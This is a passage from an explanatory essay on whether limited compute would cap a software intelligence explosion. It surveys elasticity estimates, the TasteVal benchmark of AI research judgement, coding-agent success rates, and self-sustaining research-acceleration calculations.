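Whitfill and Wu then counted experiments close in size to the largest training runs. An algorithm that suits GPT-2 may not suit GPT-4, so researchers may need bigger experiments as models grow. If the largest run becomes ten times as big, an experiment at the same fraction of its size takes ten times as much compute. On this measure, the price of an experiment rose faster than wages, even though each calculation got cheaper, and companies still devoted a growing share of their spending to experiments. The estimated elasticity was −0.10. A negative elasticity makes no sense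 in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

| Data used | Elasticity, counting plain compute | Elasticity, counting near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| All, with compute prices calculated differently | 0.89 | −0.13 |

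Whitfill and Wu describe the variations as qualitatively similar to the main results, but 0.89 is below 1 rather than above it. With equal weights, it implies a high ceiling on research input, roughly 300 times the present level.

Research compute is the weakest part of the data. Companies don't publish it regularly, so Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was always a third of training compute, based on one press report about OpenAI in 2024. Denain and Wu's figures are very different, with final training runs taking less than a tenth of OpenAI's research spending on compute. The elasticities would not change if the true ratio was a different constant, but both could be wrong if it changed over the years. The assumption also fixes the number of near-frontier experiments, which makes the near-zero estimate especially doubtful.

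### What factories can tell us about laboratories

Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu are among the researchers who expect limited compute to prevent a software intelligence explosion. In Epoch AI's *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, Erdil gives the need for experimental compute and real-world data as his main reasons. Extrapolating trends in AI's economic effects so far, he puts the full automation of remote work about a decade away, but he expects those trends to slow.

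To fill the gap in the evidence, an Epoch AI post used economists' estimate for American manufacturing, where the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital is about 0.7. If research labour and computing power had that elasticity and equal weights, AI software progress could reach at most five or six times its present speed, no matter how many AI researchers a company had.

Tom Davidson answered this argument in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). He says economists' estimates of how easily labour can replace capital in various industries imply ceilings of between 2 and 100 times the present speed. He thinks most of these ceilings are too low for AI research. The estimates usually come from settings where the ratio of workers to machines varied by about a factor of two, whereas an intelligence explosion would change it by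 many powers of ten. Estimates over longer periods also tend to be closer to 1, the value at which there is no ceiling. This may be because companies eventually adapt their work to whichever input they have in abundance. Factories take years to do this, but Davidson thinks fast AI researchers might reorganise their work in days.

He also argues that the estimates for factories are about more workers, not smarter ones. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that AI progress would be six times as fast if every researcher were as good as the best employee instead of the typical one. Eight guesses are weak evidence, but talent plausibly matters more in research than on an assembly line. A talented laboratory could design better experiments, stop hopeless ones early, or improve the software around a finished model, and only one of these has to work.

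Davidson finds a ceiling below 10 implausible and thinks the elasticity is most likely between 0.83 and 1. He bases this mainly on imagining what trillions of superintelligent researchers could do, so someone who thinks even they would need big experiments has little reason to accept it. He adds that the exact value within this range matters little in the early stages. But by the formula, a thousandfold increase in labour raises research input 10-fold at 0.83 and 32-fold at 1, which is already a threefold difference. With 100,000 times the labour, the increases are 20-fold and 316-fold.

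Despite his objections, he gives only a 10% to 40% chance that effective training compute could grow 100,000-fold in less than a year without new hardware. He and Epoch AI therefore both think it is unlikely, though they differ on how unlikely.

### Whether small experiments are enough

When algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. Davidson concludes that the supply of experiments isn't really fixed. A sceptic can reply that researchers need experiments close to frontier size, and that better algorithms don't provide any more of those. Whitfill and Wu express the number of such experiments as:

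experiments = *x* × research compute ÷ compute in the largest training run

The factor *x* measures how far researchers can extrapolate. If a test at a thousandth of full size reliably predicts the full-size result, *x* is 1,000. Greater efficiency helps the tests and the largest run equally, so it cancels out. The dispute is therefore mostly about how big *x* is and whether better researchers can raise it.

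Davidson points out that the largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run must have fallen sharply over ten years. Yet measured algorithmic progress did not slow. This is a good argument against the idea that compute strictly limits algorithmic progress. However, the number of researchers rose over the same period, and some of the measured progress may have come from using old discoveries at larger scale, as the comparison of transformers with LSTMs suggests.

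A small test can also make the wrong method look better, as Khatri and colleagues found. A laboratory with good judgement could reduce this risk by running each method at several sizes and comparing how performance changes with size, but that won't reveal a fault that appears only in very large runs.

Ho and Whitfill suggest two ways to test directly whether better research can make up for limited computing power. A company could give researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and count the useful algorithms each group finds. It could also take methods that worked in small training runs and try them in large ones. The second test would need a frontier-scale training run, so only a few companies could do it, and they might not publish the results.

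### Choosing better experiments

A researcher with good judgement needs fewer experiments to reach the same result. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured this ability in AI models on eight open-ended problems, such as choosing training data or fine-tuning a model. Each attempt could use one H100 chip for up to 40 hours. The tested model described experiments and interpreted the results, while another AI, always Claude Opus 4.8, wrote and ran the code so that the tested model's coding skill did not affect the comparison. Twenty-four human experts worked the same way, at least two on each problem, and the best human attempt on each problem set the standard.

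If the best expert needed 20 chip-hours to reach a score and a model needed 10 to reach the same score, the model's compute multiplier is 2. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had an average multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% range of 1.15 to 4.37. GPT-4, from 2023, had a multiplier of 0.03. The best models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, up from every 14 months before that.

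This is the best evidence so far that AI judgement can replace some compute. It applies to work done in sequence, where Opus 5.5 could reach the expert's result in less than half the time on the same chip. It doesn't show that a laboratory could get by with half as many chips working in parallel, because faster work and more chips are not interchangeable.

Newer models reach a given result much sooner, but their final scores have improved more slowly, doubling about every 15 months with no recent acceleration. Jaffe and Sherburn also checked 540 of the models' official submissions for new ideas. Many combined or modified published methods, but none contained a component that wasn't already in the literature. None of the human submissions did either, so 40 hours on one chip may be too little to invent one.

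The strongest experts began by measuring how much results varied from run to run, then ignored any smaller improvement. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check its result. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the problems, Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With only four problems, the drop could be chance, and the experts Opus 5.0 was compared with had known the scoring method. Still, researchers at a frontier laboratory seldom have a quick, reliable score to work towards.

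Scale is the largest uncertainty. An H100 running for forty hours at 25% of its peak speed performs about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations, or one fourteen-millionth of the compute used to train Grok 4. Jaffe and Sherburn still applied their trend to the AI Futures Model, a forecasting model for advanced AI. The estimated chance that better judgement alone would make research speed up faster and faster rose from 51% to 88%, and the median forecast for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation because it assumes that judgement improves as fast in frontier research as it does on their one-chip problems.

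### Replacing experiments with thought

A model can also make an experiment unnecessary by predicting its result. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from their descriptions and earlier results. Repeating the previous score gave an average error of 0.61 on their scale, and even a perfect forecaster would have an error of about 0.21 because of chance variation. The latest models' errors were roughly halfway between the two. On the current trend, models would close 90% of the gap around October 2030, so this skill is improving much more slowly than the compute multiplier.

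In another test, software made Opus 5.0 keep thinking while each experiment ran, until the model had produced 200,000 tokens or the experiment finished. The model often wrote down a numerical prediction and the conditions under which it would stop the run. The compute multiplier rose by 38%, though the range of uncertainty included zero improvement, and the total cost rose by 53%.

Whether this kind of exchange saves money depends on the size of the experiments. An average Opus 5.5 run cost $282, of which at most $100 was for the H100, so most of the money already went on the AI models. Having the models think longer to save a few chip-hours makes little financial sense in runs this small. The same amount of thinking would cost almost nothing compared with an experiment that occupies thousands of chips for a week.

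### Uneven research skills

Choosing experiments is only one part of research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) treats research as a set of tasks that can't easily replace one another, so the tasks AI can't do eventually limit overall progress. If AI instantly did the work that used to take three-quarters of a project's time, and people did the rest at their old speed, the project would be only four times as fast.

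OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes how unevenly coding agents help with its own research. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that in October, agents completed without human help an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. Researchers probably hand over the tasks they expect an agent to manage, so these rates may not apply to all their work.

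These figures mainly show that research labour is becoming more plentiful, but two of the detailed results bear more directly on saving compute. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, and a reliable monitor can stop a failing run before it wastes more chip time. They succeeded at only 25% of tasks that involved writing the code that runs models for users. Better code would let fewer chips serve the same users, freeing the rest for research.

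Epoch AI tested AI on its own staff's work, including graphic design and planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported in October that the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65% on the graders' list of requirements. A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher than GPT-6.2 Astra, although the two scored almost the same on Epoch AI's index of general capability. In the research tasks, models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for a first attempt and miss the most important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people.

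Epoch AI's staff mostly study AI rather than build it, so the result can't be converted into a number of chips. But a researcher with those habits would waste experiments at a frontier laboratory, where researchers have to define the problem and work out how to score it themselves. TasteVal provided a well-defined problem and a clean score, which helps explain how AI could beat experts there but fall short of an ordinary employee at Epoch AI.

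TasteVal leaves out one part of judgement, which is choosing a problem. Anthropic tested this skill with 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. Models agreed with experienced researchers about which proposal was better roughly 60% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and other researchers would agree an estimated 77% of the time. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) had six models write more than 90,000 proposals from the literature available in 2025, then compared them with what researchers published in 2026. The models matched the researchers' broad directions but were much worse at matching their specific approaches. This test would give a low score to a brilliant idea that no human had thought of, so it measures similarity to human researchers better than it measures quality.

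### AI researchers need chips too

The worked example at the start multiplied labour by 100 and held compute fixed. In practice, AI labour runs on the same kind of chips as experiments. OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day in October at list prices, and Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, puts the heaviest use at up to $23,000 a day. At $2.50 an hour, $2,400 would rent 40 H100s around the clock, though the real number of chips is probably lower because list prices include a profit margin. At the growth rate Emberson found in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, this use would multiply about 4,000-fold in a year. A company with fixed hardware would have to take chips away from experiments long before then, unless the AI researchers needed much less computing power.

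*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* includes this competition for resources in its calculation of when AI research could sustain its own acceleration. According to Jaffe and Sherburn's summary, that would require research effort to rise by about 17% for each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Reported speed-ups imply a rise of only about 9%, but that figure leaves out improvements in judgement. On TasteVal, the compute multiplier rose by about 16% per point.

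Jaffe and Sherburn calculate that adding this gain would make the loop self-sustaining over most of the plausible range, provided AI directed every experiment and laboratories spent nothing on human researchers. If a third of research spending still went to people, the loop would sustain itself only in the upper half of that range, and not at all once experiments accounted for more than about 30% of spending. Their share is probably higher than that today, since Ho and Whitfill estimate that compute makes up about two-thirds of research costs. On these figures, AI would have to replace nearly all of a laboratory's human researchers before better judgement could keep progress accelerating on a fixed stock of chips.
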